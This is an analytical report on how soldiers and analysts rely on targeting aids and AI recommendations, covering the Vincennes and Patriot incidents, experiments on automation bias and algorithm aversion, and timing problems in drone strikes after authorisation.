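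The chance that an "unknown" is a friend depends on how often transponders fail. Suppose a soldier meets 50 friends and 50 enemies, and no civilians. If 90% of the friends' transponders work, the aid reports "unknown" for five friends and all 50 enemies. If only 60% work, it does so for 20 friends and the same 50 enemies. The soldier sees the same signal in both cases, although the share of friends among the unknowns rises from 9% to 29%.

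To measure reliance, the researchers used signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple error count mixes together. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell enemies from friends. Response bias is how readily the person decides "enemy". The best response bias is:

$$\beta^* = \frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{unknown})} \times \frac{W}{M}$$

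$W$ is the harm of shooting a friend and $M$ the harm of letting an enemy go. After an "unknown", a soldier should shoot only if the other evidence, the person's appearance and behaviour, is at least $\beta^*$ times as likely for an enemy as for a friend. If $W$ is ten times $M$, $\beta^*$ is 5/50 × 10 = 1 when 90% of transponders work, and 20/50 × 10 = 4 when 60% work. A soldier who shoots on weaker evidence than this is relying on the aid too much, and one who requires stronger evidence is relying on it too little.

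In the experiment by Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, participants had difficulty estimating the aid's reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the aid appropriately. Participants who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and those who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. But belief and reliance were only weakly linked, so knowing how reliable an aid is may not be enough for someone to rely on it appropriately if they don't trust it.

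Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson then compared ways of displaying an identification aid's reliability. One display used a symbol that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion on a bar. The researchers also varied whether reliability appeared with the identification or separately. Participants distinguished friends from enemies better with the fading symbol, and they relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined reliability and identification. A likely reason is that a soldier under pressure may read "unknown" and never look at a separate gauge.

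These results support telling operators how reliable an aid is, but the researchers had set the aid's reliability themselves, so they could give a correct figure. In the field, the proportion of allied units with working transponders would change as batteries ran down or units arrived without them, and an outdated figure could lead operators to misplace their trust.

Even a plain box around a target can carry information about the target's identity if the software detects one type of target more often than another. *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System* reports an experiment in which 28 soldiers used software with this bias. If software highlights 90% of enemies but only 45% of friends, a highlight doubles the odds that a person is an enemy, raising the chance from 50% to about 67% where friends and enemies are equally common. Justin Hollands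 told Motherboard for *Can Soldiers Trust Guns That Tell Them Where to Shoot* that participants who knew of such a bias were more likely to identify targets in line with it. Participants also detected targets much better with the software than without it. The article concludes that the software helped soldiers shoot better, especially when they knew how far to trust it. But relying more on the bias improves identification only if soldiers give it the right weight.

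### When a display weakens caution

Gardony and colleagues tested a display that estimated the threat from each target. They recruited 36 American soldiers for a virtual-reality experiment and analysed data from 29. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, and the soldier had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy. The camouflage pattern was friendly, enemy or a mixture of the two. Each soldier was meant to try three versions of the display. One showed only a box around the figure, and the other two added a threat estimate, either as a bar that filled up or as a row of ten dots.

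The researchers expected the estimates to reduce errors, with the dots working best, but found little evidence that either display did. The displays did appear to change which mistakes soldiers made. With only a box, soldiers were cautious about calling a figure in pure camouflage an enemy, and they were usually right when they did. For distant figures, this caution disappeared when either estimate was on the screen. When soldiers called those figures enemies, the estimated error rate was 18% with the box alone and 33% with the dots. The uncertainty ranges for the two rates overlap, so the size of the difference is doubtful.

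Gardony and colleagues infer that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they couldn't see well. But the researchers had programmed the estimate to start out less accurate and improve as the figure approached. Soldiers answered after 3.3 seconds on average, before a distant figure had come close, so they seem to have relied on the estimate most when it was least accurate.

The display also rounded estimates to the nearest 10%, so an estimate of 96% filled all ten dots and looked the same as 100%.

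Displayed confidence may also affect how sure people are of themselves. *As Confidence Aligns (2025)*, a study of AI-assisted decisions in general rather than targeting, investigates whether people's self-confidence moves towards the AI's stated confidence. If it does, people could become more confident without becoming better at the task. Suppose an officer identifies vehicles correctly 70% of the time and feels about 70% sure. If the officer feels 90% sure after seeing a score of 0.91 but is still right only 70% of the time, the officer is less likely to ask for another look.

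### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The airliner had taken off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and was climbing on a scheduled flight to Dubai.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared data tapes from the ship that shot down the airliner with what its crew remembered. The ship's air-defence system, Aegis, combined radar tracks with other data, but the crew had to identify the type of aircraft.

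| | What the system recorded | What the captain was told |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Only a code of the kind airliners use | A military code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Altitude | Climbing throughout | Descending |
| Route | Inside its assigned airway | Leaving its route to attack |

The false military code probably came from a badly designed control. The identification supervisor selected an aircraft on the screen to read its transponder, but the equipment kept reading replies from the aircraft's original distance until someone changed the setting by hand. The supervisor selected the airliner as it left the airport and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds, during which the equipment could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. The supervisor attributed the military code to the airliner and announced a possible F-14.

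Another crew member then labelled the track "F-14" on the large screen that the captain used. The label did not show that the military code had appeared only briefly, although it had room for 24 characters, enough for "F-14? one reply only". One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement.

The large screen couldn't show live altitude, but smaller displays at individual consoles could, and they showed the aircraft climbing. A crew member still repeatedly reported that it was descending, and the captain's air-warfare adviser passed this on without checking the console in front of him. The investigators suggested that stress had led the crew member to distort the data to fit the expected attack, an effect they called "scenario fulfillment". They also considered the simpler explanation that the crew member had confused range with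 altitude.

Expectations can affect identification in much calmer conditions. In another experiment that Bryant describes, 28 Canadian reservists identified people in a simulated village. When their instructions mentioned a general threat, they reported more enemies and were slightly more likely to mistake friends or civilians for enemies. The Vincennes crew had received warnings of possible Iranian attacks that weekend and knew that F-14s had moved to Bandar Abbas.

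The Naval History and Heritage Command's later account, *The Fog of War*, offers another explanation for the altitude reports. The airliner's track number had changed from 4474 to 4131, and the system had reassigned 4474 to an American naval jet. When the captain asked about 4474, the crew correctly reported that it was descending at 450 knots, but this was the wrong aircraft. The 1988 investigation had ruled out two aircraft sharing the number 4131, but someone could still have asked about the old number. In the investigation's timeline, an operator briefly selected track 4474 when that aircraft was 110 nautical miles away and flying at 448 knots.

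Senior officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of Central Command, thought the report of a rapid descent might have been decisive. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was, because the aircraft was still approaching and not answering warnings. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire. A correct altitude on the large screen might not have prevented the attack, but it would have let the captain notice the error without relying on the adviser.

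The investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen and a way to make the transponder reader follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also wanted the most important information separated from the rest, so commanders wouldn't have to keep looking from one display to another. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci said the displays would change, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*.

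### The Patriot shootdowns

In the Patriot incidents of 2003, by contrast, the machine's own classification was wrong. On 23 March, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery had received no friendly transponder reply. The battery's crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April, a Patriot battery also shot down an American F/A-18 that had been mistaken for a missile, killing the pilot.

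Checking the console on the Vincennes would have exposed the false report of a descent, but a Patriot crew that checked its screen again would have seen the same false classification. The crew needed to see why the system had classified the track as a missile and what else the track could be, or to get information from another source. A missing transponder reply was weak evidence, since a friendly aircraft with faulty equipment would not reply either.

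### Asking for the human's judgement first

One way to keep a person's judgement independent is to ask for it before showing the machine's. Suppose software and an analyst each decide whether an object is a launcher. The software is right 84% of the time, the analyst is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. Both will be right in about 67% of cases and both wrong in about 3%, so when they agree, they are right about 95% of the time. If the analyst sees the software's answer first and copies it, they always agree but are right only 84% of the time.

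In 1988, the captain of the frigate USS Sides formed something like an independent judgement of the airliner that the USS Vincennes shot down. He was also tracking it, and saw it climbing with no sign of a fighter's radar. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command, he concluded that it was a civilian airliner but didn't tell the Vincennes, because he assumed that its more advanced radar gave a better picture. His judgement therefore couldn't inform the decision to fire.

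Asking analysts to record their own judgement first takes time. At 20 seconds for each of 2,000 detections a day, it adds about 11 hours of work. In the example above, analysts would disagree with the software on about 590 of the detections, and spending five minutes on each of those would add another 49 hours. A headquarters could save time by using the procedure only where a mistake would do the most harm, but a crew with a minute to decide might have no time for it.

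People can also become attached to their first answer. The Vincennes crew decided early that the aircraft was an F-14 and interpreted later evidence to fit. An analyst who has already recorded "launcher" may likewise look for reasons to dismiss a low score from the software. Asking analysts for a probability instead of a yes or no might make it easier for them to change their minds.

An analyst's first judgement is also not fully independent if the software chose the image, because the analyst knows that the software flagged it as suspicious, even if the score is hidden. Mixing in images that the software didn't flag would weaken that clue but give the analyst even more images to review. These added images could also serve as the spot checks that Lowrance and colleagues recommend.

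## Do people follow the machine's advice? Experiments on decisions to strike

Asking for a person's judgement before showing the machine's is also the usual way to measure how much people rely on advice. A participant identifies a target, sees a recommendation, then keeps or changes their answer. If the recommendation contradicts the first answer, four outcomes are possible.

| | The advice is right | The advice is wrong |
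|---|---|---|
| The person switches | Correct use | Following wrong advice |
| The person keeps the first answer | Rejecting right advice | Correct rejection |

Researchers usually count following wrong advice as automation bias and rejecting correct advice as algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants.

A single error proves neither, because good advice is sometimes wrong. In the earlier example, the software is right 84% of the time and the analyst 80%. When they disagree, the software is right in about 57% of cases, so an analyst who always deferred to it would be wrong in about 43% of disagreements, but would still do better than one who never deferred. An experiment therefore has to compare how often people follow advice with how often they should, given how accurate it is and what they know about its accuracy.

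Real accidents seldom allow that comparison. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) class the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 as algorithm aversion, arguing that the crew of the Vincennes rejected what the Aegis system showed. But the captain's adviser never checked the altitude on his console, so it is hard to say that he rejected it.

### A robot that guessed

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, gave people a difficult memory test presented as drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight aerial photographs of buildings for 0.65 seconds each, four marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian one. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol. The participant decided which symbol it had carried and rated their confidence, and a robot agreed or disagreed. The participant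 answered again, heard the robot's view again, and chose whether to fire a missile. To make people take the task seriously, the researchers showed them pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike.

The robot told participants that it could process such images but sometimes made mistakes. It did not actually process them, and it disagreed with participants in half of the rounds whether or not they were right.

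| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 university students | 423 American adults online |
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions about the missile reversed after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| Final answers that were right after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

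Because there were only two possible answers, a robot that disagreed with a right answer had to be wrong. In the first experiment, a person who ignored the robot would have been right about 72% of the time, while a person who switched answers at every disagreement would have been right in only about 28% of those rounds. In the second experiment, participants would have done better after a disagreement if they had chosen at random.

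An attentive participant had a clue that something was wrong. If one adviser is right with probability $a$ and another with probability $b$, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability

$$a(1-b) + b(1-a)$$

This equals one half only if $a$ or $b$ is itself one half. So if two advisers disagree half the time, at least one of them must be guessing. Participants had little chance to notice the pattern in twelve rounds, and the researchers never told them whether their answers were right. In the second experiment, participants rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85, so many of them apparently thought that they were the ones guessing.

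Given that belief, deferring to the robot was reasonable. The participants' mistake was to trust an untested machine, and the experiments measured that trust. Participants also could not check the robot's answer, because the symbol had disappeared from the screen, whereas an analyst looking at a launcher can usually zoom in, replay the video or ask for another sensor.

The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than its image on a screen. In the second experiment, people reversed 67.9% of contradicted identifications when a humanoid robot spoke to them, and 65.1% when a plain machine displayed its verdict in a text box. The result for the plain machine is more relevant because targeting software resembles the text box.

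When the robot agreed with people and they kept their answer, their confidence rose by about 16 points on a 100-point scale in both experiments, although its agreement carried no information. When it disagreed and they still kept their answer, their confidence fell by eight to nine points.

Participants were less willing to change their minds after identifying civilians than after identifying enemies, so bad advice to hold fire persuaded them more often than bad advice to shoot. Holbrook and colleagues take this as a sign of reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. Wrongly holding fire is better for civilians than wrongly shooting, though the researchers had told participants that sparing an enemy would also lead to civilian deaths.

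The task did not resemble military target identification, as the researchers acknowledge, and it was not very stressful. The experiments also did not compare the machine with a human adviser. People might have deferred to a confident stranger just as often, in which case the results would show deference to advice in general and not to machines in particular.

### Aircraft identification by cadets and civilians

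*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) compared AI advice with human advice in a survey experiment across nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. The 9,000 adults who took part classified drawings of aircraft as friendly or enemy from the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person had ten scored rounds, with seven or ten seconds to answer. In some rounds they received no advice. In the others, the adviser was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either having undergone extensive testing and training or still undergoing them. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description.

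Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence from slight knowledge. But the rate includes switches to both right and wrong answers, so a low rate isn't necessarily a sign of good judgement. Participants had averaged only 2.65 out of 5 during practice, barely better than guessing, so switching was unlikely to make their accuracy much worse.

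In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with an AI adviser, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice against a guide.

| | Public | Cadets |
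|---|---|---|
| Easier trials in the analysis | 1,592 | 516 |
| Followed wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |
| Estimated rate of following wrong advice when the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The first and last percentages describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all the trials in the analysis, including those with right advice. The 18.2% and 8.3% come from a regression that used only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are about twice as high because the advice was wrong about half the time. The higher figures are the relevant ones for a commander who wants to know how often an officer will accept a bad recommendation. Their uncertainty ranges are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets,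 whose figure is based on only 20 errors.

The 45% figures, which suggest strong algorithm aversion in both groups, are harder to accept. Four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which should give about 1,560 easier trials for the public and 524 for the cadets. The totals in the table are so close to these that they probably include every easier trial with AI advice. About 796 of the public's trials would then have had correct advice, and 718 rejections would mean that people rejected it 90% of the time. More likely, the count includes everyone who did not switch, even people who had already given the right answer, in which case most of the apparent aversion would be people agreeing with the AI.

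If that is correct, subtraction suggests that roughly 78 of the public's switches led to a right answer and 143 to a wrong one, lowering their accuracy by about four percentage points. Among the cadets, about 29 switches led to a right answer and 20 to a wrong one, a gain small enough to be chance. The AI contradicted the first answer in about half of all trials, so on these figures the public switched in about 28% of disagreements and the cadets in about 19%, far below the 58% and 67% in the drone task.

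Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and familiarity with AI protected the cadets from following wrong advice, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets may instead have been better at recognising aircraft, since they scored 77% in practice and the public scored 52%. The regression adjusts for practice scores, but a score from five rounds is a crude measure of skill. Knowledge of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once the regression accounted for whether participants were cadets or members of the public, which is some evidence against the idea that such knowledge explains the difference between the two groups.

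The groups also differed in other ways. West Point selects its students, and 72% of the cadets were men, compared with 43% of the public sample. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft had not become any easier in those three years. That is true, but people's expectations of AI may have changed.

Cadets switched nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was a machine or a person made no significant difference. The well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other one in this experiment, although testing is normally a good reason to trust an adviser. Telling people an aid's true reliability helped in the Canadian experiments, but the cadets' behaviour suggests that a false assurance would sway people as well.

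### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross studied people much closer to real targeting. They built a detailed replica of a decision-support system in military use and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Their project description, the University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, left open whether people would defer more to intelligence from AI or from human analysts.

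The researchers found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion", according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support system, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave more detailed information. They found no automation bias.

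This experiment is serious evidence against the view that soldiers automatically trust a computer more than a colleague. It has the largest military sample and the most realistic interface of any of these experiments. Shereshevsky also fairly complains that legal and ethical scholars often assume people will defer to targeting software and seldom test whether they do.

The published summaries give the direction of the effect but not its size, which matters because officers could prefer human advice and still approve many of the software's wrong recommendations. Suppose that officers approve 80% of strikes that a human analyst recommends and 70% of identical strikes that software recommends. If one in ten of the software's recommendations were wrong and the officers couldn't tell which, they would approve 70% of the wrong ones too.

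It is also unclear whether closing the gap was an improvement. According to the abstract, explanations led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations. The extra detail may have helped people separate good recommendations from bad ones, or it may have merely made every recommendation look more solid, which would have raised approval of mistaken strikes along with valid ones. To distinguish the two, an experiment has to include recommendations known to be wrong and report approval rates for them separately.

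A reader commenting on Schneier's post adds that participants in the second experiment received three pieces of source data for each strike, and that those who felt more vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, both the adviser and the officer's attitude to the enemy can affect the decision. Another reader wonders whether people behave differently when they know researchers are watching. Extra caution has no consequences in a survey, because no target escapes and nobody is waiting for the next decision. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

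### Labels in a gunner's camera

In the experiments by Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues for the Australian Army, 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy saw the software's labels while deciding whether to shoot. Each played a gunner protecting colleagues from 500 metres away, watched 12 video clips of about 20 seconds, and could shoot by clicking a mouse. In some clips a person came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In others a person walked past with a gun or a phone. The right decision was to shoot only people with a rifle or gun. Roughly a third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong labels and a third had none.

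The first 54 participants saw clear video, and the labels had no significant effect. The researchers suspected that the weapons were too easy to see, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested 27 new participants. The labels again had no significant effect.

| Label | Right decisions, clear video | Right decisions, blurred video |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.6% | 69.4% |
| None | 78.2% | 66.7% |
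| Wrong | 75.9% | 72.2% |

(The paper attributes these percentages to the clips with the cabin, but they match its totals for all the clips.)

The experiment found no significant effect, but its samples were too small to rule out a modest one. With 54 people and 12 clips each, there were about 216 decisions for each kind of label. If every decision were independent, the difference between correct and wrong labels in the clear clips would have a 95% uncertainty range from about −5 to +11 percentage points. In the blurred clips, with half as many participants, the range would be about −15 to +9 points. The experiment would have had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of roughly 11 points with clear video and 17 or 18 with blurred video. It would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the drone task, but it would usually have missed a change of five points, which could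 lead to many deaths over thousands of decisions.

Participants also had good reason to ignore the labels, which were as likely to be wrong as right and so contained no useful information about whether to shoot. Many participants said they stopped trusting the labels after noticing the first mistake. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues describe this as fragile trust, but participants were right to distrust the labels in these clips. The researchers recommend setting the labels' accuracy at 80% in future experiments, which would show whether people can benefit from a good but imperfect aid.

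The pace may also have mattered. Several participants complained that the clips were too slow and lacked urgency. Someone with 20 seconds to watch one person has plenty of time to look at the object in that person's hands, and little need for a label. Participants reported more influence from the labels when the video was blurred. For those clips, 45% said that wrong labels had affected their decision negatively and 38% said that correct ones had affected it positively, but their decisions showed no clear sign of either effect.

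The camera caused far more errors than the labels did. For clear video, the researchers' model gives a 94% chance of a correct decision about a wrongly labelled person in military clothing who is holding a rifle. The chance falls to 32% if the person is holding the camera instead. For blurred video, it falls from 87% to 20%. Most participants therefore shot a person who was holding a camera. The researchers suggest that the camera's unusual shape caused these errors. They also conclude that participants tended to hesitate before firing, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

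Participants remained confident even when they were wrong, and more so with blurred video than with clear. A reliable label might help, because people who are sure of a mistaken first impression have no reason to check it, but they would have to believe the label. In a later article on the experiments, the Australian Army Research Centre says it would be "too hasty" to conclude that such tools will have no effect in real use.

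### Why the results differ

The experiments differ in so many ways that their headline results can't be averaged into a general tendency to trust or distrust machines.

| Task | What the researchers varied | Could people check the advice? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone memory test | Whether the robot agreed, and how it looked | No | People gave way in most disagreements |
| Aircraft identification | Right or wrong advice, AI or human adviser, promised testing | Yes, in the easier rounds | Cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public |
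| Replica targeting system | AI or human source, amount of detail | Partly, with more detail | People preferred human sources until they had more detail |
| Gunner's video | Correct, wrong or missing labels | Usually | Labels had no measurable effect |

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the drone experiments varied the advice, while the Israeli experiments varied its source. The drone experiments measured whether people change their minds when an adviser contradicts them. The Israeli experiments measured whether the same kind of strike gets more approval when the advice comes from a human. A person who followed a machine's bad advice 60% of the time and a human's bad advice 70% of the time would show both strong deference and algorithm aversion. The Israeli result does not show that officers will catch the software's mistakes, because the experiments did not test that.

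Ambiguity probably explains part of the remaining gap between the drone task and the aircraft task. People in the drone task had only a fading memory to go on, and those who gave way had been less sure of their first answer (49 out of 100 on average in the first experiment, compared with 66 for those who held firm). The aircraft experiment tests the effect of ambiguity more directly, because the same people faced easier and harder rounds. In the nine-country survey, the harder rounds raised switching by only three to four percentage points, which is much too little to account for the whole gap. Part of the remainder may come from the robot, which repeated its objection and thanked people for changing their minds.

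Time pressure may make people more likely to follow the machine's advice, but none of the experiments isolates its effect. The drone task showed photographs only briefly but let participants take as long as they liked to answer. The aircraft task limited each identification to seven or ten seconds, and its harder rounds also hid more of the aircraft. An experiment on time pressure would give people the same evidence and advice, with ten seconds, one minute or ten minutes to decide. Nobody appears to have done this for strike decisions, although the dispute over rushed reviews in war largely depends on how time pressure affects them.

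High stakes seem to make people cautious, but it can be hard to tell whether they are reluctant to kill or distrust the machine. In the Israeli experiments, the gap between human and AI sources was wider when more civilians were at risk. The drone participants also imagined that children might die, but they still followed the robot, though less readily when it urged them to attack people they had identified as civilians. Experiments could separate the two motives by having the software advise against a strike that an officer favours. An officer who distrusts software would tend to ignore that warning, while one who is reluctant to kill would welcome it.

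Training is the most hopeful explanation, because armies can change it. The people with military training in these experiments deferred less than the civilians in the drone task. But only the aircraft experiment gave soldiers and civilians the same task, and it tested them in different years. None of the experiments randomly assigned people to receive training. A trial that did so would be fairly easy to run with cadets, who already have to attend courses.

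The participants' own skill may be as important as their attitude to AI. A person who can't recognise the aircraft has only the adviser to go on, and so has no independent reason to reject a wrong answer. If so, army analysts who lose practice because the software does most of the work would become more dependent on it. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues warn of a similar loss in ethical judgement, which they call "moral deskilling".

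### A long shift with a usually accurate system

All of these sessions were short. The aircraft survey took cadets a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian session lasted about 20 minutes. In the drone, aircraft and video tasks, the advice was wrong about half the time, and an army would be unlikely to field a system that unreliable. The more realistic danger is that an officer who has approved hundreds of good recommendations will approve a bad one late in a shift.

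Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is consistently very accurate than with one whose accuracy varies. This is probably because checking rarely reveals a mistake, so people check less. If so, the cadets' low error rate could understate how often people would accept a very accurate system's mistakes. Officers using such a system might still make fewer errors in total, because it would give them fewer wrong recommendations. If the software is wrong in 1% of cases and officers accept 80% of its errors, 0.8% of its recommendations lead to a wrongful approval. If it is wrong in 20% of cases and they accept 10% of its errors, the figure is 2%.

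Studying how officers respond to rare errors takes many hours. Researchers need roughly 100 wrong recommendations to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, what share of them officers catch. If the software is right 99% of the time, officers would have to review about 10,000 recommendations, which would take 500 hours at three minutes each. Giving wrong advice half the time reduces this to ten hours, but it also makes the software unworthy of participants' trust, which some of them notice.

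The experiments provide little evidence about errors of omission, in which people miss something because the system raised no alert. In the aircraft task, participants who received no advice had no chance to revise their answer, so Kahn and colleagues could not measure such errors. The Australian clips without labels came closer to testing for them, but each clip showed one person, and participants were asked to decide about that person. None of the tasks tested whether people notice a bad casualty estimate. There is no guide for checking how many people are sleeping in a house, as there is for identifying an aircraft by its wings.

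Participants also decided alone, while real strikes involve several people and a set of procedures. Kahn and colleagues point out that commanders could cause overreliance by ordering staff to trust software more than its accuracy warrants, even if no individual officer were biased. They suggest laboratory experiments with whole teams.

An army could collect better evidence in its own exercises by inserting known errors into the recommendations and recording how many the staff caught. It could make the errors rare, spread them over long shifts, and include mistaken casualty estimates as well as mistaken identities. Officers who knew about the planted errors would probably look harder than usual, so the results would tend to overstate how well they normally catch errors. The army could reduce that effect by running the test for months, until looking for planted errors had become routine.

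## Armed drones: what happens between authorisation and impact

The experiments ended when the participant made a final choice. In a real drone strike, the weapon still has to reach the target. That can take from a few seconds to more than half an hour, and the facts behind the approval can change during that time.

### What the operator sees

A drone's operator may be far from both the target and the launch site. Farrell (2026), in *Inside the Ukrainian drone unit controlling Russian-occupied Crimea's highways*, describes soldiers using a catapult to launch attack drones the size of a small car. Pilots who could be anywhere in Ukraine then steer them over satellite internet.

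What the operator knows about the target's surroundings comes largely from the drone's camera. At distance $d$, a camera with viewing angle $\theta$ shows a scene of width

$$w = 2d\tan(\theta/2)$$

The table assumes a camera with a 40° field of view, an image 1,280 pixels wide and a person half a metre wide. The speed is 200 km/h, which Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) gives for the Hornet, an American-designed attack drone that Ukraine uses.

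| Distance to target | Width of the scene | Width of a person in the image | Time to impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 728 m | 1 pixel | 18 seconds |
| 500 m | 364 m | 2 pixels | 9 seconds |
| 300 m | 218 m | 3 pixels | 5.4 seconds |
| 100 m | 73 m | 9 pixels | 1.8 seconds |

As the drone approaches, the operator sees the target more clearly but sees less of its surroundings. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, the Hornet's cameras pick up targets at 300 to 500 metres on average, which leaves five to nine seconds before impact.

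Enemark notes in *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* that controlling a drone by satellite from another continent delays the link by a few seconds, which leaves less time to abort if a civilian enters the target area. Suppose the picture takes one second to arrive, the operator takes two seconds to react and the command takes one second to reach the drone. The operator then can't respond to anything that happens in the last four seconds before impact, during which the drone travels 222 metres.

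Jamming drowns out the radio link with noise and can cut the operator off from the drone altogether. Some Russian vehicles carry their own jammers, so the link may fail just as the drone gets close enough for a clear picture. Operators therefore have a reason to approve early, while they can still send a command but can't see much. In *«Знайшов – уразив»*, a Ukrainian report from October 2026, Martyshchenko quotes praise for software that marks a target a kilometre away, when the operator may not see it at all. An operator who approves at that point is relying on the software's label.

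### Three ways to control the approach

| Arrangement | Last human decision about a particular target | Role of the software's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A person steers to impact | Moments before impact, if the link holds | Can inform the person throughout |
| A person marks a target and software completes the approach | When the person marks it | Can inform the person until then |
| A person authorises a type of target in an area | None | Triggers an attack when it passes a cut-off |

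Once a person marks a truck, the software's main task is to keep following it. A high score for that task means the drone is probably still following the same truck, but not that the truck is military.

If a person authorises only a type of target, the drone is an autonomous weapon system, because it selects the particular target itself. The authoriser can still use an estimate, but it has to cover everything the drone might encounter. Suppose the software mistakes 5% of civilian vehicles for military ones, its errors are independent, and the drone attacks the first vehicle it classifies as military. On a road with only civilian traffic, the chance that it attacks one of the first 20 vehicles is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

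The phrase "last-mile" autonomy can hide this difference. In The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, it means that a pilot selects an object and the drone continues towards it even if the link fails. Wood and colleagues also use it for weapons that make the final selection themselves within limits people have set. They expect the main problems with both to be reliability and targeting mistakes. For example, they question the training of a South Korean anti-tank missile, whose software learned from more than 800,000 images (800,000 frames make less than ten hours of video).

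### Nine seconds

In this invented case, an operator marks a parked rocket launcher and leaves the approach to software.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 500 m | The screen shows "launcher, 0.97" and nobody nearby. The operator approves the strike and marks the launcher. |
| 2 seconds | 389 m | Jamming cuts the link. The operator's picture freezes and the drone flies on. |
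| 4 seconds | 278 m | A cyclist comes round a barn, 25 metres from the launcher and riding towards it. |
| 9 seconds | 0 m | The drone hits the launcher as the cyclist reaches it. |

The score of 0.97 for the target's identity may have been right throughout, but the estimate of civilian harm went out of date. It was zero at approval and should have been one at impact. A stricter cut-off for the identity score would not have protected the cyclist.

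The risk of such a change depends on the length of the gap. If people pass the launcher at random, once every ten minutes on average, the chance that at least one arrives within $t$ minutes is

$$1 - e^{-t/10}$$

This is about 1.5% for a gap of nine seconds and 95% for a gap of half an hour. Longer gaps may become more common. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car and sent the images to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera, sending the drone off course for about 20 minutes before it recovered. The method could let software complete approaches of 100 kilometres or more, which would take half an hour at the Hornet's speed.

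### Recall, expiry and a renewed check

A recall option lets the operator call off an attack after approving it. Recall requires a working link, someone still watching and enough time. Even if the link had held in the invented case, with a four-second delay the command would have reached the drone one second before impact, with 56 metres left to fly. The drone might not have been able to turn away by then, and it would have needed somewhere safe to crash.

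Designers also have to decide what the drone does when the link fails. If the drone breaks off its attack, the cyclist survives, but the enemy can then stop any attack by jamming the link. Preventing this is a main reason for putting the software on board. Wood and colleagues call software that takes over after a lost link a "fail-safe", although it protects the mission rather than people like the cyclist.

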